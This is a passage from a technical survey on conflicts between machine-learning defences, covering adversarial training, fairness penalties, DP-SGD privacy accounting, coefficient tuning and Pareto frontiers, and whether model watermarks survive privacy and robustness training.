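| Equal accuracy for A and B | −0.67 | 90.9% | 0 | 71.4% | 2.13 |
| Highest accuracy under attack | 0.24 | 89.9% | 17.6 points | 77.0% | 2.21 |

The most accurate classifier makes more errors on B because B is spread out. Equal accuracy requires moving the threshold left, towards A. But A's inputs are tightly packed, so an attacker could then push many of them across the threshold. Robustness requires moving the threshold right, which protects A but misclassifies more of B. For this distribution and this kind of classifier, the conflict between equal accuracy and robustness is unavoidable.

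The last row also shows that adversarial training can create unfairness by itself. The gap between the classes more than doubles, although the objective has no fairness term. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) gives empirical and theoretical evidence that adversarial training can cause serious differences between classes in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. These classes are kinds of object, such as cats and lorries, and not necessarily groups of people. The differences matter for fairness when the classes correspond to groups or when one group's images are harder to classify.

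The conflict disappears if the classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues found them to be in standard image datasets. Some classifier can then label every input correctly, even under attack. That classifier has no accuracy gaps and no equalised odds gap, though it may have a demographic parity gap. The large class disparities on those datasets must therefore come from current training methods and limited data.

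Several methods reduce the disparities. *To be Robust or to be Fair* proposes a framework called Fair Robust Learning. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that the disparities are related to both the class an altered image comes from and the class the model mistakes it for. It balances the two during training and reports a significant improvement, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory. These methods show that some of the disparity is avoidable, but not how much would remain under the best possible training.

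### Adversarial training with DP-SGD

Adversarial training fits DP-SGD's privacy accounting much better than a group penalty does, because the search for a damaging alteration uses only one image and the model's current parameters. Removing someone's image therefore removes only its altered copy and gradient, and clipping limits the effect on the summed gradient. Batch normalisation would break this separation by making each image's output depend on the rest of the batch. A private network therefore needs another way to rescale its internal signals.

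Some methods train on several altered copies of each image. If DP-SGD clipped the gradients of four copies separately, one person could shift the sum by $4C$, and the noise would have to be four times as large. Averaging the four gradients before clipping keeps the limit at $C$. The survey *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) reports that Wu and colleagues (2023) do this when they combine DP-SGD with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Bu and colleagues (2022) build DP-SGD into the adversarial training objective itself and keep its privacy guarantee.

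A model can keep its privacy guarantee and still perform poorly. Hayes and colleagues (2022) found that models trained with both adversarial training and DP-SGD generalise worse, and the survey classifies the pair as a conflict on that evidence. Clipping is one plausible reason. In a logistic regression, the length of an example's gradient is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct label. If an attack lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6, the gradient becomes about four times as long. Adversarial training therefore produces longer gradients, and the developer must either clip more of them or raise the limit $C$ and add more noise. Robust training also benefits from large networks and a lot of data, but DP-SGD adds more total noise as a network grows.

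These training difficulties do not prove that the goals are incompatible. The exponential mechanism shows that privacy and robustness are compatible at least when choosing from a fixed list. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, none of them trained on the private data, and scores each by its accuracy under attack on 50,000 private images. One image can change a score by at most 1/50,000. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the mechanism has at least a 99% chance of choosing a model whose accuracy under attack on those images is within 0.05 percentage points of the best candidate's. Privacy reduces accuracy very little here because the developer did the hard part, finding a robust model, without the private data.

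Practical remedies apply the same idea only partly. The survey describes work in which developers train a model on public data and then fine-tune it privately with carefully chosen settings, which can improve the trade-off. How much this helps depends on how closely the public data resemble the private data. A hospital with rare kinds of scan may have no suitable public data, and its model would then have to learn robust features from records that DP-SGD is designed to obscure.

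## What choosing the coefficients can and cannot achieve

When two aims really conflict, a developer can still decide how much of each to give up, usually by trying different coefficients. The results depend on whether the model is already on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that no achievable model dominates. One model dominates another if it does better on at least one goal and no worse on the rest. A model below the frontier can improve on every goal at once, but after reaching the frontier it can improve on one goal only by doing worse on another.

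In the earlier model, the task loss is $(\theta-3)^2$ and the penalty is $\theta^2$. Every $\theta$ from 0 to 3 is on the frontier, because any change that lowers one term raises the other. A run that ended at $\theta = 4$ would have a task loss of 1 and a penalty of 16. Moving to $\theta = 2$ keeps the task loss at 1 and cuts the penalty to 4, but from there no coefficient can lower both terms. Tuning therefore only partly resolves the conflict. It can recover what a model loses by being off the frontier, but once the model is on the frontier, tuning can lower one term only by raising the other.

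In practice nobody knows where the frontier is, and its position depends on what the developer holds fixed. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues on house numbers, dropout raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the model without it was below the frontier. The TRADES results on CIFAR-10 look more like a frontier, since every increase in the coefficient raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy. Yet later models with larger networks and more data beat all of those results on both measures.

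Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found the same in translation. They trained transformers to translate English into both French and Chinese and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Each network had a clear trade-off curve, and networks with two to four times as many layers had better curves throughout. When they replaced Chinese with Romanian, the training losses still traded off, but the test results did not, and a split of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages. Romanian had only 610,000 training examples against 41 million for French, so its test results depended mostly on how well the split limited overfitting.

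### The coefficient as an exchange rate

A model that exactly minimises a weighted sum with positive coefficients is on the frontier for those losses, because any model that dominated it would have a lower weighted sum. When all the terms are convex, every point on the frontier also minimises some weighted sum.

Suppose the developer wants the lowest task loss $L$ that keeps a penalty $R$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the standard argument that some coefficient achieves this:

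1. Under mild conditions there is a number $\lambda^* \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, for which $\nabla L + \lambda^* \nabla R = 0$ at the best permitted parameters.
2. If $L$ and $R$ are convex, so is $L + \lambda^* R$.
3. A convex function is at its lowest wherever its gradient is zero, so the best permitted parameters also minimise the weighted sum with coefficient $\lambda^*$.

The multiplier measures how much the task loss falls per unit of a small increase in the penalty limit. In the one-parameter example, a limit of 1 gives $\theta = 1$, a task loss of 4 and a multiplier of 2. Raising the limit to 1.1 lowers the task loss to 3.81, a drop of about twice the increase in the limit. The multiplier is 1 at a limit of 2.25 and 5 at a limit of 0.25, so each further equal reduction in the penalty raises the task loss by more than the last. The developer usually knows the limit but not the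 multiplier, and so has to search for the coefficient even when one is sure to exist.

Few defences meet the convexity condition. A logistic regression meets it if the fairness penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average scores before the model converts them to probabilities. If the penalty uses average probabilities instead, as in the batch of eight loan applicants, even a logistic regression does not meet the condition. Neural networks almost never do. The guarantee also covers only the losses, so varying the coefficient may reach every combination of task loss and penalty but still miss some combinations of accuracy and measured protection.

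### A compromise that no coefficient reaches

Ramirez and colleagues adapt a small example to show what can go wrong without convexity. The model has one parameter $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, the task loss is $\cos x$, and the penalty is $\sin x$. As $x$ rises, the task loss falls and the penalty grows, so the best choice is the largest $x$ that keeps the penalty within its limit. For a limit of 0.5, that is $x = \pi/6$, with a task loss of 0.866.

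The table shows the weighted sum $\cos x + c \sin x$ at this solution and at both ends of the range, for one value of the coefficient $c$ just below 1 and one just above.

| $x$ | Task loss | Penalty | Sum, $c = 0.9$ | Sum, $c = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\pi/6$ | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| $\pi/2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

For every coefficient below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, the same point as with no penalty, and the model exceeds the limit. Above 1, the minimum moves to 0, where the penalty is zero although the limit is 0.5, so the task loss is higher than necessary. At exactly 1, 0 and $\pi/2$ are both minima. No coefficient puts the minimum at $\pi/6$ or anywhere else between 0 and $\pi/2$.

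Setting the coefficient to the Lagrange multiplier, 0.577 here, does not help. The gradient of the weighted sum is zero at $\pi/6$, as the argument for convex problems requires, but the sum is at its maximum there. Gradient descent would move to 0 if it started slightly to the left of that point, and to $\pi/2$ if it started slightly to the right. Which end a run reaches can therefore depend on its starting point as well as on the coefficient.

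A plot of penalty against task loss shows why. The achievable pairs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and all pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The lowest such line that touches the arc always touches it at an end. More generally, minimising a weighted sum misses any stretch of the frontier that bulges away from the ideal point. As the coefficient rises, a developer would see a sudden jump from the model with the lowest task loss to the one with the lowest penalty. The loan example has a similar jump, where a constant classifier becomes preferable to the accurate model once the coefficient exceeds about 4.4.

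The limitation comes from adding the terms. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest of the weighted losses instead of their sum, avoids this limitation. With a weight of 1 on the task loss and 1.73 on the penalty, the two weighted terms are equal at $\pi/6$. Moving in either direction raises one of them, so $\pi/6$ minimises the larger term. Lagrangian training, which adjusts the coefficient during training, can also reach this point.

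### Whether large networks have nearly convex frontiers

A model with one parameter may be a poor guide to networks with millions, because a large model can imitate a mixture of others. Suppose a developer keeps both end solutions of the cosine-sine example and tosses a coin to choose between them for each input. The expected task loss and the expected penalty are then both 0.5, whereas the best single model with the same penalty has a task loss of 0.866.

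*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that randomising between models in this way always makes the frontier convex, so weighted sums can reach all of it. In a lending model, however, the outcome of some people's applications would then depend on chance. Publishing both models would also use both of their privacy budgets.

A sufficiently flexible network might not need the coin, since it could behave like one model on some inputs and like the other on the rest. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, turn this idea into a bound on the duality gap. That is the difference between the lowest task loss that meets the limit and the value

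$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\min_\theta\,\big[L(\theta) + \lambda\,(R(\theta) - \epsilon)\big]$$

which a developer can compute with weighted sums alone. In the cosine-sine example with a limit of 0.5, the best $\lambda$ is 1 and the value is 0.5, exactly what the coin toss achieves, so the gap is 0.366. For a rich class of classifiers trained on samples, the gap is with high probability at most

$$(1+\Delta)(M\nu + \zeta)$$

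Here $\nu$ measures how far the nearest single model can be from a mixture of models, and $M$ measures how fast the losses change with the model's output. $\zeta$ is the error from using a finite sample. $\Delta$ grows with the multipliers, so it is large when the limits are hard to meet. With $M = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and both $\nu$ and $\zeta$ at 0.01, the gap would be at most 0.06.

*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) extends the result to adversarial training with rich model classes such as convolutional networks. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) extends it to limits that must hold for practically every input instead of on average.

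These theorems make near-convexity plausible for large networks, but nobody knows $\nu$ for a real network, and the bound assumes that training finds the global minimum of the weighted sum. Even if it does, Chamon and colleagues prove only that one of the minimisers nearly meets the limits. Other minimisers may not, like the two tied ends of the cosine-sine example.

*SURF* (2026) shows that sweeping the coefficients reaches the whole frontier if a one-to-one change of parameters makes every objective strongly convex. Ordinary neural networks are unlikely to meet this condition. A strongly convex function has only one minimum, but a network's loss usually has several equally good minima because swapping two hidden units leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

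Xin and colleagues compared their French–Chinese sweep with five methods that adjust weights or gradients during training. If weighted sums had missed a large region of the frontier, some of these methods might have reached it, but all of them ended up on the curve that the sweep had traced. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) made a more relevant comparison, on accuracy and bias in the Adult census data. A search method that does not assume convexity produced a frontier similar to that of weighted sums, but needed fewer settings to cover it.

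Hu and colleagues found a large gap in the other direction, but in a tiny model, a linear network with a single hidden unit trained to predict three torques of a robot arm. In 100,000 runs with random coefficients, the solutions clustered around models that did well on only one or two of the tasks. Two gradient-balancing methods found compromises among all three that no weighted sum had reached. The same theory predicts that a network with at least as many hidden units as tasks can fit all of them as well as possible at once, so the frontier shrinks to a single point. That cannot happen with accuracy and demographic parity when repayment rates differ between groups, because both goals apply to the same decisions.

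According to *PINNverse* (2025), neural networks typically have frontiers with both convex and concave parts. The paper studies networks that must obey physical equations, so the claim may not carry over to defences. A large unreachable region is probably uncommon in big classifiers with a fairness penalty. None of these experiments combines robustness, fairness and privacy in one objective, which is the case where the question matters most.

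### The cost of a search

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with a penalty on its density, the share of its weights that are active. They wanted a density of at most 50% and accepted results within one percentage point of this target. They began with a very low and a very high coefficient and repeatedly tried the geometric mean of the two coefficients whose densities bracketed the target.

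| Run | Coefficient | Density | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

Tuning one coefficient took seven runs of about eight minutes each, a modest total of about an hour. Ramirez and colleagues also say that overshooting the target hurts performance, but their figures do not show this. The model with a density of 25.3% was as accurate as the one with 84.5%, so a developer who cared only about the limit and training accuracy could have stopped after two runs.

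A second experiment shows more clearly how overshooting reduces accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one of the two classes. They tried 20 coefficients from 0 to 100. Increasing the coefficient from 1 to 2.15, the next value, raised the average from 54% to 75% but cut accuracy from 99.5% to 74%. None of the 20 brought the average within a percentage point of 70%, where a model could have had 84% accuracy. Lagrangian training settled on a multiplier of 1.83, so a fixed coefficient near that value would probably have worked too. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found one.

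The search grows quickly with the number of penalties. Bisection works for one coefficient because density falls steadily as the coefficient rises. With three penalties, each coefficient can change the effect of the other two, as in the example where restoring defence A undid defence B. Trying every combination of five values for each coefficient takes $5^3 = 125$ runs, which is 17 hours at eight minutes a run or four months at a day a run. Using three random seeds for each combination would triple that time, and five values may still be too few to find a narrow range like the one between 1 and 2.15.

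Results also depend on other training settings, such as the learning rate. Xin and colleagues simulated searches that tried only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting the starting point of such a grid changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A comparison of coefficients that uses such a coarse grid may therefore mostly reflect how well the learning rates tried suited each coefficient. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* proposes searching many coefficients with less compute through population-based training, which develops many runs side by side and concentrates on the promising ones.

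### Choosing by the wrong measurement

A search selects the setting that scores best on the developer's test, so testing with a weak attack can lead to the wrong choice. In the ExGrad comparison on CIFAR-10, the setting that scored best under PGD did worst under AutoAttack, by a small margin, and had the lowest clean accuracy. A developer who tuned with PGD alone would have chosen it. The same can happen with privacy if the developer picks the coefficient that best defeats a weak membership-inference attack. Running the strongest attack on every candidate avoids the problem but adds computation to each of the 125 runs.

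Small validation sets create a similar problem even when the attack is strong. On 1,000 examples, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If 125 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-looking one would score about 3 points above its true accuracy. In practice, all the settings are tested on the same examples, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

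Fairness gaps are harder to measure because each group supplies only part of the data. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and the validation set has 100 people from each group. A model that approves 55% of one group and 45% of the other has a true gap of 10 points, but about a 25% chance of showing a gap of 5 or less on this set. A search over many such models would probably find one that appears to pass. Chamon and colleagues similarly note that a small sample from a minority group makes it harder for the developer to enforce a limit on that group's behalf. A fresh test set, not used in the search, would reveal most of these false successes.

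### The privacy cost of tuning

The chosen coefficient can reveal something about the training data. Papernot and Steinke (2021) show this in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* using a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its objective has one coefficient, which weights classification errors against the size of the parameters. On 40 synthetic points, raising the coefficient made the classifier less accurate. After they added eight outliers to one class, a coefficient of about 8 worked best, so someone who saw only the chosen value could guess whether the outliers were in the data.

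This is a problem for the common practice of tuning without privacy and then training again with DP-SGD. The final run has a privacy guarantee, but its settings come from runs that had none. Even if every run is private, the search adds to the total privacy loss. Releasing the best of $m$ runs, each with a budget of $\varepsilon$, can use a total budget of up to $m\varepsilon$, and Papernot and Steinke show that this bound cannot be lowered for some algorithms. Seven runs at $\varepsilon = 1$ would then have a total budget of 7, and the factor $e^\varepsilon$ would rise from 2.7 to about 1,100.

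Tuning reveals considerably less about the data if the number of runs is random. The developer draws the number from a suitable distribution, picks each run's settings at random from a fixed list, and releases only the best result. If the number of runs is fixed and large, a poor best result means that every run went badly, which is strong evidence about the data. If the number is random, a poor best result is weaker evidence, because there may have been only a few runs.

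For pure differential privacy, an earlier result by Liu and Talwar gives a total privacy loss of $3\varepsilon$ when the number of runs follows a geometric distribution. Papernot and Steinke lower this to $2\varepsilon$ with a logarithmic distribution, however many runs the developer expects to make. But the search may be very short. With an average of ten runs, there is a 27% chance of doing only one.

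The guarantee does not cover searches that use earlier results to pick the next setting. The seven-run bisection above is such a search, so a private version would need a separate analysis or would have to count the full privacy loss of every run. The developer also has to score the candidates on held-out records or count the extra privacy loss from scoring them on the training data.

Doubling or tripling the privacy budget may overstate the privacy loss from tuning. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) constructs a case where the general bound is nearly exact, but finds that the bound is not tight for tuning DP-SGD. It also notes that researchers still commonly tune a private method exhaustively and report the privacy loss of a single run. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, reduce both privacy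 loss and computation by tuning on a random subset of the data and extrapolating the best values to the full set.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) recommends avoiding the privacy loss from tuning where possible, by tuning on similar public data or, if there are none, using sensible default settings. Otherwise, it advises developers to report the privacy guarantee for the final run and, ideally, the weaker guarantee that includes the search. When a developer combines three defences, the search over all their coefficients counts towards the privacy budget, including those unrelated to privacy.

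### Three weights for accuracy, fairness and privacy

In *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026) tune three weights in a single objective. One network rewrites each person's record, a second makes the prediction from the rewritten record, and a third tries to infer the person's gender from it. The rewriting network's loss is a weighted sum of the prediction error, the demographic parity gap and a term that rewards hiding gender, with weights that add up to 1. Privacy here means that an attacker cannot infer gender from the model's output, which is different from hiding whether someone was in the training data.

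Ekanayake and colleagues removed one weight at a time. The table gives their results for Adult, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than \$50,000, and COMPAS, where it predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The symbols for the fairness and privacy weights are swapped between the paper's formula and its discussion. The column headings follow the discussion, which fits the numbers better.

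| Dataset | Accuracy weight | Fairness weight | Privacy weight | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gender inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 76.3% | 0.0 points | 96.4% |
| Adult | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 90.9% | 8.8 points | 67.7% |
| Adult | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 73.8% | 0.0 points | 100.0% |
| COMPAS | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 48.8% | 0.0 points | 90.1% |
| COMPAS | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100.0% | 10.4 points | 84.1% |
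| COMPAS | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 99.8% | 3.7 points | 99.8% |

The Adult model with no accuracy weight very probably predicts that everyone earns \$50,000 or less. About 76% of the people in the Adult data do, so predicting this for everyone would produce a gap of exactly zero and almost the same accuracy as the model has. Its underlying probabilities must still vary, because the attacker uses them to infer gender 96.4% of the time, which would be impossible if they were identical. On COMPAS, the model with no accuracy weight also has a gap of zero, but its accuracy is 48.8%, so reversing all its predictions would make it more accurate.

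The results only partly support Ekanayake and colleagues' conclusion that the weights give explicit control over the three goals. The accuracy weight has a clear effect on most of the datasets. The fairness weight is less consistent. Removing it widened the fairness gap on Adult and COMPAS but slightly narrowed it on a German credit dataset, from 14.3 points to 13.3. The privacy weight alone determines very little, since the attacker's success on Adult was 96.4% in one setting and 67.7% in another with the same weight of 0.5.

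The accuracy figures in the weight table are also hard to believe. Nobody can predict reoffending with 100% accuracy, and the same method reaches only 67% on COMPAS in the main comparison. The models may have had access to the outcomes they were predicting, or the table may report accuracy on the training data. Either way, the table cannot show what the trade-offs would look like for new people.

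The main comparison has the selection problem described above. Ekanayake and colleagues tried 50 settings of their method and averaged the results of the five most accurate that met, or came closest to meeting, targets for fairness and privacy. On Adult this gave 83.2% accuracy and a parity gap of 1.6 points. The reported spread of 0.15 points comes from five runs picked for high accuracy, so it greatly understates the uncertainty.

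Ekanayake and colleagues replaced a grid search for the weights with 50 successive updates, each meant to raise the weight of the largest loss the most. But the update rule, Adam, divides each gradient by its own recent size, so as written it raises all three weights by nearly the same amount. The researchers report that the method was 16 to more than 50 times faster than a grid with 21 values of each weight, or 9,261 combinations. If the values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, only 231 of those combinations add up to 1 as the method requires, so a sensible grid would have been about 40 times smaller.

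The privacy results need a different baseline. Ekanayake and colleagues treat 50% as the attacker's score from guessing, but about 67% of the people in the Adult data are men, so an attacker could score that by always answering "man". The attacker's 67.2% against their method is therefore close to ideal, but so are the 68.1% and 69.0% against two simple methods that add noise to the data. On COMPAS, where 80.9% of the records are of men, the attacker scored only 54.8% against their method, far below what it would have scored by always answering "man", so this result is better evidence of a weak attack than of a strong defence.

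## Experiments that combine defences, retune them or separate them

A developer can also apply two existing defences to one model and measure each defence again. Two linked studies co-written by the computer scientist N. Asokan did this for dozens of pairs. The first tests whether marks that prove who owns a model survive DP-SGD and adversarial training. The second uses such results to derive rules for predicting which defences clash.

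### Ownership marks under two defences

Owners mark a model because a thief can copy it, or train an imitation on its answers. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 image classifiers to test three kinds of mark:

- A backdoor watermark adds 100 "trigger" images that have nothing to do with the task, such as traffic signs in CIFAR-10, and gives each a random label. Only a model that trained on them should know the labels.
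- Radioactive data are training images with imperceptible alterations, here 10% of the set. A model that trained on them has a lower loss on the altered images than on the originals.
- Dataset inference adds nothing. It checks whether the owner's training images lie unusually far from the suspect model's decision boundary, as they would if the model derived from them.

The first two marks enter through the training data, and the third only involves examining the finished model. None is a penalty term, so no coefficient weighs it against the task loss. The experiments measure loss of protection in the finished model, regardless of how the gradients behaved during training.

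Szyller and Asokan call a pair a conflict if combining the two defences lowers clean accuracy by more than 10 points, accuracy under attack by more than 10 points, or watermark accuracy, the share of trigger labels that the model reproduces, by more than 30 points. Radioactive data fail if the difference in loss drops below 0.01, and dataset inference fails if its p-value rises above 0.001. They ran DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 3$. Adversarial training allowed changes of up to 10/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They averaged the figures for pairs over ten runs.

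| Measure | Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark accuracy | Watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| | With DP-SGD | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| | With adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Radioactive loss difference | Radioactive data alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| | With DP-SGD | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| | With adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
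| Accuracy under attack | Adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| | With watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| | With radioactive data | 95% | 69% | 81% |

DP-SGD ruined the watermark but left radioactive data usable. The watermark's trigger images are outliers that the network has to memorise one by one, and clipping and noise limit what it can learn from any single image. There are thousands of radioactive images, and they all push the network in a few shared directions. A watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants, and the sentences planted in Waheed and colleagues' poisoning experiment also overcame DP-SGD only in large numbers.

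Adversarial training had the opposite effect. It erased the radioactive mark, as expected, because it teaches a network to ignore small changes to an image. The watermark survived intact, contrary to what Szyller and Asokan had expected, but accuracy under attack fell. They suggest that the randomly labelled images create small regions near the ordinary images where an attack can more easily cause a misclassification.

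Some of these verdicts depend on the thresholds. By the researchers' own formula, a watermark is convincing if an unrelated model would be very unlikely to match as many trigger labels. With ten classes, such a model matches each random label with probability 1/10. Its chance of matching at least 36 of 100 is

$$\sum_{k=36}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{100-k} \approx 3\times10^{-12}$$

The chance that an unrelated model would match 30 of the 100 labels is about 2 in 100 million. So on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the damaged watermark would still identify the model, although a thief would have less of it left to remove. On CIFAR-10 the watermark no longer identifies the model, because an unrelated model would match at least 12 labels about 30% of the time. But the private CIFAR-10 network was only 38% accurate on ordinary images, against 92% without a defence, and a network that inaccurate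 was unlikely to memorise the watermark's 100 traffic signs. Szyller and Asokan record no conflict over accuracy here because they compare the combined defences with DP-SGD alone, which was equally inaccurate.

Dataset inference passed every test, with p-values below $10^{-30}$ under both defences, but it can also flag models that were not stolen. Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained a separate model on each, and dataset inference identified the second model as stolen from the first, with a p-value of $10^{-12}$. The results under both defences are therefore less reassuring than they seem, because a test that produces such false positives would be expected to survive most defences.

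### A doubtful 82% under attack

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 82% accuracy under PGD at 10/255, although it was a small ResNet-20. The best model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.3% against smaller perturbations of 8/255, though under AutoAttack, which is a harder test.

Szyller and Asokan give the clean accuracy as 88% in one table and 82% in two others. If 82% is right, the attack had no net effect on accuracy. With radioactive data, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack were both 81%. The attack was almost certainly too weak. One possible cause is that the search was too short, which can't be ruled out because the paper does not give the number of PGD steps. Another is hidden gradients.

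The fall from 82% to 65% is therefore hard to interpret. The watermark may have made the network less robust, or it may have left the network just as fragile but easier for a weak attack to fool. The Fashion-MNIST result, a fall from 69% to 51%, starts from a more believable level, but it varied by 11 points between runs, and clean accuracy also fell by 7 points. The watermark probably interferes with adversarial training, but by an unknown amount.

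The choice between the two clean accuracy figures also affects the conclusion about accuracy. With the watermark, the adversarially trained network was 78% accurate, 10 points below one figure and 4 below the other. A statistical test could not rule out a loss of more than 10 points on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, so the researchers raised the limit to 11 points, found that both datasets passed, and reported no conflict.

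### Weaker settings and separate training

Szyller and Asokan relaxed one defence in each conflicting pair to see whether the other would recover, but found no good compromise. This suggests that the conflict was not only a result of setting both defences too strong.

With DP-SGD, watermark accuracy stayed below 50% at all three privacy budgets tested. Using more trigger images helped somewhat, in line with the explanation above, but the conflict remained on all three datasets. With adversarial training, cutting the attack limit from 0.25 to 0.1 removed the watermark conflict on Fashion-MNIST but left the model without meaningful protection against larger changes. The test attack used the same reduced limit, so part of the improvement came from an easier test. The conflict remained on CIFAR-10. Raising the share of radioactive images to 20% and 35% left the mark near zero under adversarial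 training and lowered clean accuracy.

Using 25 trigger images instead of 100 improved accuracy under attack and resolved the conflict on MNIST, but not on the other two datasets. Szyller and Asokan object that the smaller set weakens the proof of ownership, since on CIFAR-10 the chance of an accidental match rises from $10^{-92}$ to $10^{-18}$. Both probabilities are too small for the difference to matter in court, so smaller trigger sets look like a more promising compromise than Szyller and Asokan allow.

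Another experiment separated the mark from the defence by applying the defence only to the ordinary images. A separate optimiser trained the same network on the marked images without the defence.

| Pair | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and DP-SGD | Watermark accuracy | 36% → 97% | 30% → 99% | 12% → 67% |
| Watermark and adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | 88% → 89% | 51% → 51% | 65% → 69% |
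| Radioactive data and adversarial training | Loss difference | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.000 → 0.002 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

With DP-SGD, separation restored the watermark fully on the two easier datasets and mostly on CIFAR-10, without reducing clean accuracy, because the clipping and noise applied when training on the trigger images had been the obstacle. With adversarial training, separation changed almost nothing, because the network still learns from ordinary images to ignore small alterations like those that make up the radioactive mark.

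With separate training, some steps have neither clipping nor noise, and Szyller and Asokan leave open whether the network is still differentially private. The guarantee for the private images should hold, because training on the trigger images, like FairDP-SGD's penalty on public data, uses no private records. The owner must choose the trigger images and labels without looking at the private data, and every step that uses a private image must still go through DP-SGD. The trigger images get no protection, but traffic signs with random labels don't need any. Radioactive data could not be exempted from DP-SGD in this way, because the marked images are altered copies of private ones.

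### The Def\Con rules

In their survey of combined defences, Duddu and colleagues build on these results to argue against writing several defences into one training objective. Many of the methods they surveyed reconcile two defences this way, but often by giving up some accuracy or some strength in each. Every new pair requires redesigning the defences, and the resulting methods are often tied to particular models. Explanations and fingerprints also have no obvious form as a penalty. The survey found no earlier work that combined more than two defences.

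That case rests on a reading of the literature. Duddu and colleagues did not run an experiment comparing a joint objective with the alternative, and the lack of earlier attempts with three terms does not show that using three terms would fail.

A simple alternative is to place the defences at different stages, with one changing the data before training, one acting during training and one working on the finished model. The watermark experiments already show that this is not enough, since DP-SGD destroyed a mark that came from an earlier stage. Def\Con refines the idea with a short series of questions about a first defence and a second one applied after it:

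1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, they conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset, because it then overrides the first. If the second makes only local changes or none, they are compatible.
2. If the stages differ, does the first defence depend on a weakness of the model? If not, the two are compatible.
3. If it does, does the second defence reduce that weakness, even as a side effect? If so, they conflict.

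The backdoor watermark alters the data before training, and DP-SGD then acts during training. The watermark relies on a network's tendency to memorise a few odd examples with arbitrary labels, a weakness that DP-SGD reduces. Def\Con therefore predicts a conflict, and watermark accuracy on MNIST did fall from 97% to 36% with both defences in place.

The same questions give the wrong answer for radioactive data. Def\Con treats every data mark as a backdoor and so predicts that DP-SGD will remove it, but the mark survived. Def\Con correctly predicts a conflict between the watermark and adversarial training, but its explanation is wrong. It predicts the conflict on the assumption that adversarial training suppresses backdoors, but in Szyller and Asokan's experiments the watermark kept at least 97% accuracy and robustness fell instead. A developer who trusted the explanation would check the watermark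 and could miss the loss of robustness.

Duddu and colleagues add that combining differential privacy with other defences uses no extra privacy budget. This is true of anything done to the finished model and of adding a fixed set of watermarks, but not of every change to the training data. For example, the filter that Yaghini and colleagues analysed, which drops records to balance the groups, can triple the budget.

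### Eight earlier pairs and 30 new ones

Earlier work had tested eight pairs of defences, six of them in the study by Szyller and Asokan. Def\Con classified seven correctly and the different-stages rule four. Because most of the eight were compatible, Duddu and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and on conflicting pairs. Def\Con scored 90% on this measure and the different-stages rule 40%. However, the researchers had refined Def\Con using the same literature, so the 90% is weak evidence of how well it would classify new pairs.

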